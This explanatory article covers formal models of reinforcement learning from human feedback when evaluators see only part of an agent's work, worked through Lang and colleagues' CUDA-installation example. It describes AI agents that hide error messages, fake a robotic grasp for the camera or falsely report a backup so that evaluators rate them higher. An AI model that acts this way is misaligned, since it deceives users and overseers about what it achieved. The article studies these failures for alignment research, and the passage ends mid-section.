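# Learning from feedback when evaluators see only part of what happened: formal models

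## What training on human feedback assumes about the evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a score that an engineer wrote in advance. People compare samples of what the system did, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the system then trains to do well by those predictions. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, list ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems that developers have tuned with RLHF or its variants. The usual mathematical account of the method assumes that whoever judges the behaviour has seen all of it. This is nearly true when people judge a short clip of a video game, but false when they judge a software agent that spends a night changing files. Theorists have begun to work out what training rewards in the second case.

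### States, policies and returns

The account starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the world is in some state, which describes everything relevant at that moment. The agent takes an action, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states, s = (s₀, s₁, …, s_T), is a trajectory.

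A reward function R attaches a number to each state. In this setting the numbers stand for the values of the evaluator, the person or system whose judgments drive the training. Adding them up along a trajectory gives its return:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1, when all rewards count equally. A policy usually produces many trajectories, some more often than others, so its true value J is the average of G over those trajectories, weighted by how often each occurs. An optimal policy is one with the highest J.

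An agent has to set up software for a graphics card, a case that Lang and colleagues also use. It first installs a driver and then a toolkit that depends on the driver. An episode can end in three ways, to which we assign illustrative rewards. The toolkit works, which is worth 2 to the user; the installation fails and leaves the system broken, worth −1; or the agent leaves the machine untouched, worth 0. The intermediate states carry no reward, so with γ = 1 the three returns are 2, −1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, a toolkit that works two steps after the start would give a return of 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. From here on, γ is 1.

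### From comparisons to a reward function

R exists only in the evaluator's judgment, so nobody can give it to the learner directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate it from pairwise comparisons. The method runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that a neural network predicts. In the second, the software takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person, who marks one clip as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. In the third, the reward network trains on all the answers so far, and the policy then trains on the network's updated predictions.

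The method needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, given in under an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers.

To learn from a choice, the reward network needs a hypothesis about how returns produce choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule, also familiar to statisticians as the Bradley–Terry model:

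P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here s ≻ s′ means that the evaluator prefers s to s′. The sigmoid σ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and β > 0 measures how closely choices follow returns. The returns of the working toolkit and the untouched machine differ by 2, so at β = 1 the evaluator picks the working toolkit with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881 and picks the one with the lower return about one time in eight. The probability of picking the working toolkit rises to 0.998 at β = 3 and falls to 0.55, close to chance, at β = 0.1.

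The rule can be derived rather than assumed. Suppose the evaluator perceives each option's worth with random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing an option equals the exponential of its worth divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' worths. With two options, where each option's worth is its own βG, this fraction equals the sigmoid above.

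Real people do not choose like this, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the rule as an optimistic assumption because the problems with human judgment in practice should be at least as bad as those that arise with such an orderly evaluator. The model is also optimistic in assuming a single evaluator whose values never change and whose mood does not affect the choices.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal

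Under these assumptions, if the evaluator sees every trajectory in full, feedback determines everything the learner needs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof of this.

Pick one trajectory r as a reference point. Let the evaluator compare another trajectory s with r again and again. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the share of answers in favour of s settles on the exact probability p = P(s ≻ r). The sigmoid rises strictly from 0 to 1, so each probability corresponds to exactly one input, and the inverse function recovers it: σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Therefore

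G(s) = G(r) + (1/β) · ln(p/(1 − p))

Repeating this for every s gives all returns in terms of the single unknown G(r). In the installation example, with the untouched machine as the reference and β = 1, the evaluator prefers the working toolkit in 88.1% of comparisons, and ln(0.881/0.119) = 2. The evaluator prefers the broken system in 26.9%, and ln(0.269/0.731) = −1. The returns are therefore c + 2 for the working toolkit, c − 1 for the broken system and c for the untouched machine, where c = G(r) is still unknown.

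Adding a constant c to every return does not change the ranking of policies, because each policy's trajectory probabilities sum to 1 and so the constant changes every policy's J by exactly c. In this literature, the return function is called identifiable because unlimited feedback determines it up to an added constant that affects no decision. If β is also unknown, the learner can recover only the product βG, which multiplies all the returns by the same positive factor and also leaves the ranking unchanged.

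The proof depends on the evaluator making mistakes. An evaluator who always picked the better trajectory would reveal the order of the returns but not the distances between them, and Skalse and colleagues point out that order alone is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an installation attempt succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise breaks the system. If success has a return of 2, a broken system −1, and leaving the machine alone 0, the attempt is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 on average, slightly better than leaving the machine alone. If a broken system had a return of −5, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the attempt would be worth −2.2. Error-free comparisons would be identical in the two cases, but Boltzmann errors distinguish them because they become rarer as the gap between returns widens.

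The result can still fail if evaluators make errors of a different kind. In their own training, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Such an evaluator would prefer the working toolkit to the untouched machine in 84.3% of comparisons, and a learner that applied the plain inverse sigmoid would estimate the gap as 1.68 instead of 2. It would estimate the gap between the untouched and the broken machine as 0.89, and the gap between the working and the broken one as about 2.3. The two smaller gaps add up to about 2.6, so no return function fits all three frequencies. A learner that included the random answers in its model would recover the right numbers, so the theorem depends on an accurate model of the evaluator.

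### Why the reward function can stay open

The comparisons pin down G, the worth of whole trajectories. They do not pin down R, which spreads that worth over single steps. The best-known case is potential shaping. Suppose that rewards attach to moves from one state to the next, as they do in Skalse and colleagues' version of the model. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from state x to state y by adding

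γΦ(y) − Φ(x)

Along a trajectory, these additions mostly cancel. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it moves on, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. If the potential is zero wherever episodes end and equals the same number k in every starting state, all returns fall by k. This constant shift doesn't affect comparisons between trajectories or which policy is best.

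In the installation example, let the state "driver installed" have potential 1.5 and every other state potential 0:

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| start → driver installed | 0 | 1.5 |
| driver installed → toolkit works | 2 | 0.5 |
| driver installed → system broken | −1 | −2.5 |
| start → machine left untouched | 0 | 0 |

A successful installation still has a return of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and a failed one has a return of 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. The two reward functions give every complete episode the same return, even though they seem to reflect different opinions about the driver.

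The cancellation matters because if the agent received 1.5 for installing the driver and never lost it afterwards, it could collect reward endlessly in a longer episode by removing and reinstalling the driver. Potential shaping prevents this by subtracting 1.5 for each removal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that additions of this form never change which policies are optimal, and that without further knowledge of the environment, any other addition may change them. A small stray bonus can do disproportionate damage. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a learned reward gives a little credit for a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the goal gives far more reward but commits the agent to a long unrewarded stretch afterwards, so the policy with the best average reward stays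 at the intermediate step.

Skalse and colleagues show that Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories leave exactly two things about the reward undetermined: potential shaping with an equal potential in all starting states, and the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. Neither affects the optimal policy while the environment stays the same. But if the learned reward is used in a new environment where some of those transitions become possible, the feedback gives no guarantee that their rewards are correct.

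### When the evaluator does not see everything

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes an early case of evaluators being misled in the same project. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen although the hand held nothing. The evaluators compared clips that showed a flat image from one angle, and they rewarded what looked like success. The team fixed this particular case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

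The proof above shows that the method fails when the evaluator's choices are based on a different return from the one the evaluator cares about. Suppose that a real grasp and a hand hovering in front of the camera produce the same picture. An evaluator who compares the two can only guess, so each wins half the time, and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The standard learner treats feedback as if the evaluator had seen the full trajectory, so it estimates that the two have equal returns. More comparisons increase its confidence in this error, even if the choices follow the Boltzmann rule perfectly and the data are unlimited.

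People who evaluate software agents normally see only part of what the agent did. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such ratings. In their version of the installation example, the agent can hide error messages by sending them to /dev/null, which discards all input on Unix-like systems. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the agent never attempted the installation or tried, failed and hid the message. If the user assumes the better case, that the agent never tried, they will rate the output with no errors above an honest error report, and training will teach the agent to hide errors.

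By late 2026, much more of the work went unseen. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, describes coding agents building eleven features of a phone app overnight in 14.6 hours. One agent managed the others. For each feature, a fresh agent wrote the code and supplied interface tests and a screen recording as proof, and two other AI reviewers checked the change. A full record of the night existed, but Blahunka gave the transcripts to another agent to analyze, and that agent estimated that it would put about a tenth of the time in the wrong category. The account gives an idea of the evidence someone would use to judge a night's work, though nothing in it suggests that the agents misled anyone or that anyone trained a model on the outcome. Anthropic's developer guide, Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, also gives advice for products whose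 users face long silent turns and then read a final report.

Even when a task is long and the evaluator is far from the work, a hidden step does not harm feedback if its value shows up in something the evaluator can inspect. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. The agents wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to watch the work to know that the theorem was proved. The proof could not show whether the agents had behaved acceptably along the way, so for that the team relied on sandboxes, a check on every command and a monitor that reviewed each action. Much ordinary work, including a tidy installation, has no equivalent of Lean's checker.

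### How the problem became formal

The first mathematical treatments of the problem focused on the objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective, the proxy, includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The paper proves (in its first theorem) that if the machine's optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as some of an omitted attribute remains, the machine can give up a little of it, put the freed resources into an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

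How bad that is depends on how much the designer values the unmentioned attributes and how far they can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, under the constraint that the squares of the four levels sum to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each and, if no attribute can go below zero, lowers the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the designer's utility rose at first, flattened and then dropped quickly, and every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually left the designer worse off than at the start. A second theorem gives general conditions under which the loss can grow without limit.

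An evaluator with a partial view can produce a proxy that leaves out attributes, because feedback has trouble rewarding what nobody sees. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer omits the attributes, and no evaluator reasons about what might be hidden. Their remedy, in which the designer keeps revising the proxy in response to the current allocation of resources, even assumes that the designer can see that allocation.

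Also in 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked how an evaluator could get an AI system to reveal what it may know about events behind the camera. They named this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

Lang and colleagues model the evaluator's limited view by changing one assumption of the standard account. The policy still has access to the full state, and the evaluator still has fixed values and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. But the evaluator now receives only observations, forms a belief about which trajectories might have produced them, and compares the expected returns under that belief. A table of probabilities called the belief matrix records these beliefs. For simplicity, they assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes the harder case of an agent that tells the evaluator directly what happened.

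## Modelling what the evaluator sees and calculating what training rewards

The calculation starts with a list of everything that can happen in an episode and produces one number for each policy, its apparent value J_obs. Standard training raises J_obs whether or not the true value J also rises. Lang and colleagues do the full calculation for the installation example, with higher stakes than the illustrative returns of 2, −1 and 0.

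### States, trajectories and the log

In their version, the agent has to install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general programs on graphics cards. It can install CUDA with ordinary logging or with error messages sent to /dev/null. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p if the drivers are in place and always fails otherwise. The evaluator sees only the log.

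| State | What has happened | Reward | New line in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | start | 0 | none |
| I | drivers work | 1 | drivers installed |
| W | CUDA works, ordinary logging | 10 | CUDA installed |
| W_H | CUDA works, errors suppressed | 10 | CUDA installed |
| L | CUDA failed, ordinary logging | −5 | error message |
| L_H | CUDA failed, errors suppressed | −5 − r | none |
| T | the agent has stopped | 0 | none |

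The penalty r ≥ 0 measures how much worse the user finds a failure when the agent concealed it. Every episode has four states, s₀ to s₃, and an agent that stops early stays in state T for the remaining steps.

Eight trajectories are possible. The agent can stop at once. It can try CUDA without the drivers, which fails either visibly or out of sight. It can install the drivers and then stop. Or it can install the drivers and then try CUDA, which fails visibly, fails out of sight, succeeds with ordinary logging, or succeeds with the errors suppressed.

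The last column of the table is the observation function, which Lang and colleagues write in general as P_O(o | s), the probability that the evaluator sees o when the world is in state s. In this example it is deterministic, because each state either always adds the same line to the log or never adds one. A random observation function would suit a log that sometimes loses messages, or a reviewer who opens one file in ten. The probability of a whole sequence of observations is then the product of the probabilities at each step.

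The eight trajectories produce only five different logs. An empty log can mean that the agent stopped at once or that it tried CUDA without the drivers and hid the failure. A log with only the drivers can mean that the agent stopped there or that it went on, failed and hid the error. A log with both successes doesn't show whether the agent had suppressed error messages, but this doesn't matter to the user because there were no errors to hide.

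A modeller can also treat a fact as unobserved when the evaluator has the relevant information but cannot work the fact out. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, told Daniel Filan in the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that he had in mind facts that an AI system can deduce and a person cannot. For example, a chess program that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent in effect observes the value of positions that the opponent never reaches. The paper proves nothing specific about limited reasoning, so the comparison only motivates the model.

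### What the evaluator believes

The evaluator knows what happened if only one trajectory can produce the log. Otherwise, they assign a probability to each trajectory that could have produced it. Let p_H be the probability they give to a hidden CUDA failure when the log mentions only the drivers. They give the remaining 1 − p_H to the possibility that the agent stopped. For simplicity, Lang and colleagues use the same p_H for the empty log. When the log reports both successes, the evaluator gives probability p_W to ordinary logging and 1 − p_W to suppressed errors.

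These probabilities make up the belief matrix B, which has a row for each of the five logs and a column for each of the eight trajectories. Every row sums to 1. Only eight of the 40 cells are above zero, because this evaluator assigns zero probability to any trajectory that could not have produced the log. The general model allows any probabilities in B, even for trajectories that could not have produced the log, so B can describe an evaluator who is gullible, paranoid or mistaken about how the software works.

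A more demanding option is to derive B from Bayes' rule. The evaluator then starts with a prior over policies, B(π), which gives the probability that the agent follows each policy π. If P^π(s) is the probability that π produces trajectory s, the belief after a log o is

B(s | o) ∝ P_O(o | s) · Σ_π B(π) P^π(s)

where ∝ means that the evaluator rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that p = 0.5 and that the evaluator initially finds it equally likely that the agent would stop after the drivers or go on to CUDA with errors suppressed. Stopping always leaves a log that mentions only the drivers, and the other policy leaves one half of the time, so p_H = 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3. An evaluator who initially thought suppression twice as likely as stopping would arrive at p_H = 1/2. Policies with ordinary logging never produce this log once the drivers are in place, so they drop out of the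 calculation.

In this version, suspicion comes from an opinion about agents combined with knowledge of how often installations fail. The evaluator must also know the true probabilities of the environment and calculate without error. Lang and colleagues' main results do not depend on this version, but they use it in some examples to find out how RLHF does when the evaluator reasons as well as possible.

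### From beliefs to choices

The evaluator values a log at the average return of the trajectories that could have produced it, weighted by the evaluator's belief in each. In matrix notation this is the product B·G, which turns a column of eight returns into one of five expected returns. If r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, installing the drivers and stopping has a return of 1, and installing them and hiding a CUDA failure has a return of 1 − 6 = −5. The log that shows only the drivers therefore has an expected return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

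The evaluator then compares logs by the Boltzmann rule, with expected returns in place of true ones:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

A log that shows the drivers and then a CUDA error is unambiguous and worth −4. At β = 1, the evaluator prefers the log without the error with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881. If the agent had hidden a failure and this were visible, the evaluator would compare −5 with −4 and prefer the hidden failure with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.269. The evaluator assigns probability 1/2 to a hidden failure, but still usually prefers the log without the error because the other log shows a certain failure.

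When the evaluator sees every trajectory in full, B has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the rule reduces to the ordinary one. Lang and colleagues place their rule within reward-rational choice, a framework by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) that treats many kinds of human feedback as choices between options. In that framework, a "grounding function" links each option to the trajectories it stands for. Here, the evaluator's beliefs serve as the grounding function.

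### What a standard learner infers

The standard learner applies the inverse sigmoid to the evaluator's choices as if they were verdicts on full trajectories. Take any trajectory u as the reference. If observations are deterministic, each trajectory s has exactly one log O(s), and the calculation gives

(1/β) · ln(P(s ≻ u)/P(u ≻ s)) = (B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(u))

The last term is the same for every s. Up to an added constant, the learner therefore infers

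G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

This is the apparent return, the return the evaluator expects after reading the log. The table lists it for all eight trajectories, with numerical values for r = 1 and p_H = 0.5.

| Trajectory | Log | Belief, given the log | G | G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | empty | 1 − p_H | 0 | −p_H(5 + r) = −3 |
| No drivers, hidden CUDA failure | empty | p_H | −5 − r = −6 | −p_H(5 + r) = −3 |
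| No drivers, visible CUDA failure | error | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Drivers, then stops | drivers | 1 − p_H | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) = −2 |
| Drivers, hidden CUDA failure | drivers | p_H | −4 − r = −5 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) = −2 |
| Drivers, visible CUDA failure | drivers, error | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Drivers and CUDA work, ordinary logging | drivers, CUDA | p_W | 11 | 11 |
| Drivers and CUDA work, errors suppressed | drivers, CUDA | 1 − p_W | 11 | 11 |

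Trajectories with the same log always have the same apparent return. An agent that stops after the drivers has a true return of 1 but an apparent return of −2, because the evaluator suspects it of hiding a failure. An agent that did hide a failure has a true return of −5 and the same apparent return of −2.

The apparent returns also show what rewards the learner attributes to the user. If we add 3 to each return, which changes no decision, we can reproduce them all with state rewards of 1 for the drivers, 13 for CUDA, −2 for a visible failure and 0 for a hidden one. The user's actual rewards are 1, 10, −5 and −6, so the learner sees no penalty for a hidden failure where the user has one of 6.

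A set of state rewards fits neatly here partly by luck, because the evaluator happens to be equally suspicious of the empty log and the log that mentions only the drivers. If the evaluator were more suspicious of one than the other, the apparent penalty for a visible failure would depend on whether the drivers were in place, and no fixed reward for state L could express that. This problem does not arise in Lang and colleagues' derivation, because the learner can assign any return to any trajectory. A learner that had to build returns out of state rewards would need to compromise between the two penalties, and the derivation does not include a rule for doing so.

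### What the policy then maximises

Once the learner has inferred G_obs, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average of it:

J_obs(π) = Σ_s P^π(s) G_obs(s)

Lang and colleagues state in a proposition that, with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, a policy is optimal according to standard RLHF if it maximises J_obs, whatever its true value J.

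The example has six policies that follow a fixed plan. With p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, their values are as follows.

| Policy | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | −3 |
| CUDA without drivers, ordinary logging | −5 | −5 |
| CUDA without drivers, errors suppressed | −6 | −3 |
| Drivers, then stop | 1 | −2 |
| Drivers, then CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |
| Drivers, then CUDA with ordinary logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |

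The last two policies are the only real competitors, and they differ only when the CUDA installation fails. For the honest one, the log settles every question, so

J = J_obs = 11 − 15(1 − p) = 3.5

For the one that suppresses errors, the true value is

J = 11 − (15 + r)(1 − p) = 3

and the apparent value is

J_obs = 11 − (10 + p_H(5 + r))(1 − p) = 4.5

Suppressing errors makes the user half a point worse off on average but looks a point better to the evaluator, so standard training selects it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy raises its apparent value by making the evaluator overestimate what it achieved. Choosing among the six plans at random gives a weighted average of their values, so no mixture can beat the best single plan on either actual or apparent value.

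A modeller can apply these steps to a new case by changing the list of states, the observation function and the beliefs. Most of the work is finding the ambiguous logs. When a log has only one possible explanation, the true and apparent returns are equal and the standard learner makes no mistake.

### When observations are random

The derivation of G_obs assumes that each trajectory has a single log. With a random observation function, a trajectory can have several, and the learner's data show only how often the evaluator prefers the trajectory overall, which is an average over the logs. The inverse sigmoid of an average is not the average of the inverse sigmoids, so the last step of the derivation fails.

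Suppose that the logging software loses the CUDA error message half of the time, while the evaluator's beliefs stay the same. The evaluator then values the log of a CUDA failure with ordinary logging at −4 if the message is there and −2 if it is missing. The average is −3, which is how Lang and colleagues define G_obs in the random case. But the standard learner does not arrive at −3. When the evaluator compares the failure with an agent that stopped after the drivers, whose log has a value of −2, they prefer the failure with probability 0.119 if the error message is there and 0.5 if it is missing. The overall frequency is 0.310. At β = 1, the inverse sigmoid converts this to a gap of −0.80, so the learner assigns the failure a value of −2.80. With a successful installation as the reference, the same method gives −2.57.

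The two estimates differ from each other and from −3, so no return function fits all of the evaluator's choices. The learner can only fit them approximately, and the policy it then prefers may not be the one with the highest J_obs. This matters less when β is small, because the sigmoid is almost a straight line over small gaps. At β = 0.1, the first comparison gives −2.998. A learner that stored the log the evaluator read could also avoid the problem, because each log has a single expected return.

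### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers no longer train a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the policy directly to favour the answers evaluators preferred. Lang and colleagues argue that DPO still learns the same G_obs implicitly, so it can make the same errors as a method with a reward model.

Their argument uses a more general method from *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023), of which DPO is a special case. The method trains a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Subtracting the expected value of what comes afterwards from the value of an action leaves the reward for that action, so every Q-function determines a reward function. The algorithm adjusts the Q-function until these rewards agree with the evaluator's preferences.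 According to Lang and colleagues, a theorem in that paper shows that the resulting policy maximises an implicit reward that matches the preferences as well as possible. If the preferences come from an evaluator who read only the log, the implicit returns that match them are again G_obs.

The extension describes where training ends up if it converges, and convergence can be less smooth than with a fixed reward model. *Inverse Preference Learning* reports that the implicit reward and the policy both keep changing during training, which sometimes makes training unstable. Its experiments used robotics benchmarks and left language models to future work. The main point still holds because all these methods learn only from the evaluator's choices, which are the same for any two trajectories with the same log.

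### An evaluator who knows the policy

In the calculation so far, the evaluator applies one belief matrix to every policy. Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows which policy produced the log, knows all the environment's probabilities and reasons by Bayes' rule. For this evaluator J_obs = J, even if observations are random.

The proof takes a few lines. Write B^π for the beliefs of an evaluator who knows that the policy is π. The apparent value is

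J_obs(π) = Σ_s P^π(s) Σ_o P_O(o | s) Σ_s′ B^π(s′ | o) G(s′)

Here s is the trajectory that occurred, o is the log, and s′ runs over the trajectories the evaluator considers possible. Summing P^π(s) P_O(o | s) over all s gives P^π(o), the overall probability of the log, which leaves

J_obs(π) = Σ_s′ Σ_o P^π(o) B^π(s′ | o) G(s′)

By Bayes' rule, P^π(o) B^π(s′ | o) = P^π(s′) P_O(o | s′). For any fixed s′, the probabilities P_O(o | s′) sum to 1 over all logs, so they disappear, and the remaining sum is

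J_obs(π) = Σ_s′ P^π(s′) G(s′) = J(π)

The evaluator may misjudge single episodes, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

In the example, an evaluator who knows that the agent always suppresses errors after installing the drivers will be certain that a log mentioning only the drivers means a failure. Then p_H = 1, and J_obs = 11 − 0.5 × 16 = 3, the true value. If the evaluator knows that the agent always stops after the drivers, p_H = 0 and J_obs = 1, which is also correct, so no single p_H is right for both cases.

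For this reason the result gives little protection during training. Suppose a half-trained agent installs the drivers, then suppresses errors in two thirds of episodes and stops in the rest. An evaluator who knows this has p_H = 0.5, as in the tables. The agent's apparent value, 2/3 × 4.5 + 1/3 × (−2) ≈ 2.33, equals its true value, 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 ≈ 2.33, as the theorem requires. But the learner uses the same feedback to rank other policies, and under the evaluator's beliefs the policy that looks best is to suppress errors every time. Training therefore produces an agent whose apparent value, 4.5, is higher than its true value, 3.

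If the evaluator then learned about the change, p_H would rise to 1 and the honest policy would look better again, at 3.5 against 3. Filan described this difficulty in the interview, saying that evaluators rate an agent before its training is complete, and that to be accurate their beliefs have to match a policy that depends on those beliefs. Emmons replied that the paper takes the final policy as given and does not analyse how training reaches it. The team had, however, thought about an evaluator who chooses B strategically to get better behaviour, for instance by being more suspicious than the evidence supports.

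Emmons also distinguished accurate reasoning from adequate evidence. When a robot works in a room without a camera, even an evaluator with perfectly calibrated expectations of what robots do in such rooms will give the same feedback whatever the robot does.

No real evaluator comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. They would need to know the probability of every action in every state, which for a neural network means being able to predict it completely, and then perform exact Bayesian inference over all trajectories. Lang and colleagues remark that such an evaluator could calculate the policy's expected return directly, without any observations. That evaluator would have little reason to train the agent on comparisons.

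### How realistic the modelled evaluator is

Lang and colleagues cite research that counts against the Boltzmann rule, including work on inconsistent choices, sensitivity to risk and the habit of underestimating how long tasks will take. They call the rule optimistic, and Emmons's interview with Filan makes the reason clearer. Emmons explained that the limited view determines which facts the evaluator takes into account, while the Boltzmann rule determines how noisily they weigh those facts. Noise of exactly this form helps the learner, which infers how strong the evaluator's preferences are from how often they make errors. Filan doubted that anyone could really do this. He suggested that a learner could get the same information on weaker assumptions by asking people to choose between gambles, such as a given probability of one trajectory or a guarantee of another.

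The defence works for proving that training can fail, because if the learner goes wrong with such orderly feedback, noise can't be the cause. But it doesn't show that every real evaluator would produce a worse policy than the modelled one. For example, a very cautious evaluator might judge each log by the worst explanation for it. That evaluator would value the log that mentions only the drivers at −5, lower than a visible failure at −4. Suppressing errors would then have an apparent value of 3, compared with 3.5 for ordinary logging, so training would select ordinary logging, the honest policy.

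The same caution does harm if CUDA installations succeed only one time in ten. The user would then do best if the agent stopped after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, but the cautious evaluator would rate that at −5. Training would instead favour an honest attempt at CUDA, which would usually fail and has a true value of −2.5. So a different choice rule can change which mistake training makes, and in a particular case it can prevent one.

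Lang and colleagues use a small example to show that no pattern of evaluator answers prevents mistakes in every case. The agent has three actions, a, b and c, which lead to end states of the same names, except that action c leads to state a with a small probability ε. States b and c look the same to the evaluator, and a looks different. States a and b are worth the same, and c is worth more. The only condition on the evaluator's answers is that, for any two observations, the probabilities of preferring each sum to 1.

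Suppose, for example, that the user wants a backup. Action a does nothing and says so, action b reports a backup that does not exist, and action c makes a real one but visibly fails one time in ten. A real backup is worth 1 and everything else 0, so c is the best action, with an expected value of 0.9. The evaluator cannot tell a falsely reported backup from a real one, so the learner has to give both the same reward. If that reward is higher than the one for a visible lack of a backup, the learner prefers b, because b produces the good-looking report every time and c only nine times in ten. If it is lower, the learner prefers a. If the two rewards are equal, the learner has no reason to prefer any of the actions.

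Whatever the evaluator answers, training never singles out c. The problem is therefore what the evaluator can see, so better judgment or more careful instructions to raters would not fix it. The example assumes that the evaluator has no other evidence, because a single attempt to restore a file would distinguish b from c.

The belief matrix is a strong idealisation because it has a column for every possible trajectory. This is manageable with seven states and four time steps, but a machine with just 20 on-off settings has about a million states and about 10¹⁸ possible three-step paths through them. Nobody who reads a log holds beliefs about each path. Lang and colleagues concede that people instead form beliefs about a few features of what happened, such as whether the software works.

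The modelled evaluator also has no memory, so B, G and β stay the same across comparisons. A real user who discovers a hidden error will be more suspicious of the next log that shows no errors, but representing that change in this model would require a new belief matrix. Later models give the evaluator an internal state that can change.

A last restriction is that observations depend on the state and not directly on the agent's action. The modeller can work around this by recording in the state how the agent acted, as the CUDA example does. The user gets the same working installation whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, but the model has two states for it, W and W_H, and likewise two for failure, so the log can depend on how the agent ran the command. This requires a larger set of states and so a larger belief matrix. A message from the agent to the evaluator could also be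 made part of the state, but the matrix would then also have to specify how far the evaluator believes each thing the agent might say.

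## Judging whether a policy inflates its performance or pays to look good

Training that maximises J_obs can select a policy with a low J, but one cannot tell from these two values why that policy looked better than its rivals. The evaluator may have overestimated its work, or the agent may have spent effort correcting an underestimate. Lang and colleagues define a separate failure for each case and prove that, apart from ties, a badly chosen policy always shows at least one of them.

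### Two kinds of error

The evaluator overestimates a trajectory when its apparent return is above its true return, and underestimates it when the apparent return is below. The two errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At most one of them is above zero for any trajectory. In the CUDA example with r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, the evaluator values the log that mentions only the drivers at −2, and so overestimates a hidden failure by 3 and underestimates an innocent stop by 3.

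Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the evaluator's average overestimation and underestimation errors over the trajectories a policy produces. If half of all CUDA installations succeed, the agent that suppresses error messages has Ē⁺ = 1.5 and Ē⁻ = 0, because the evaluator judges its successes correctly. Keeping the two averages separate is important because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in J_obs, as they do for an evaluator who knows the policy.

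A change of policy can raise or lower either error, so there are four kinds of behaviour. Lang and colleagues use "misleading" for raising an error and "informing" for lowering one.

| | Raises the error (misleading) | Lowers the error (informing) |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Inflating: the agent hides an error message | The agent reports a failure that the log would have missed |
| Underestimation | The agent leaves good work looking suspicious | Justifying: the agent shows evidence of good work |

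Inflating and justifying both raise the evaluator's opinion, so training on that opinion rewards both. The other two lower it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Justifying is usually welcome, and some inflating is an accident of how the task looks from outside. Lang and colleagues therefore add a second condition to each and compare the policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

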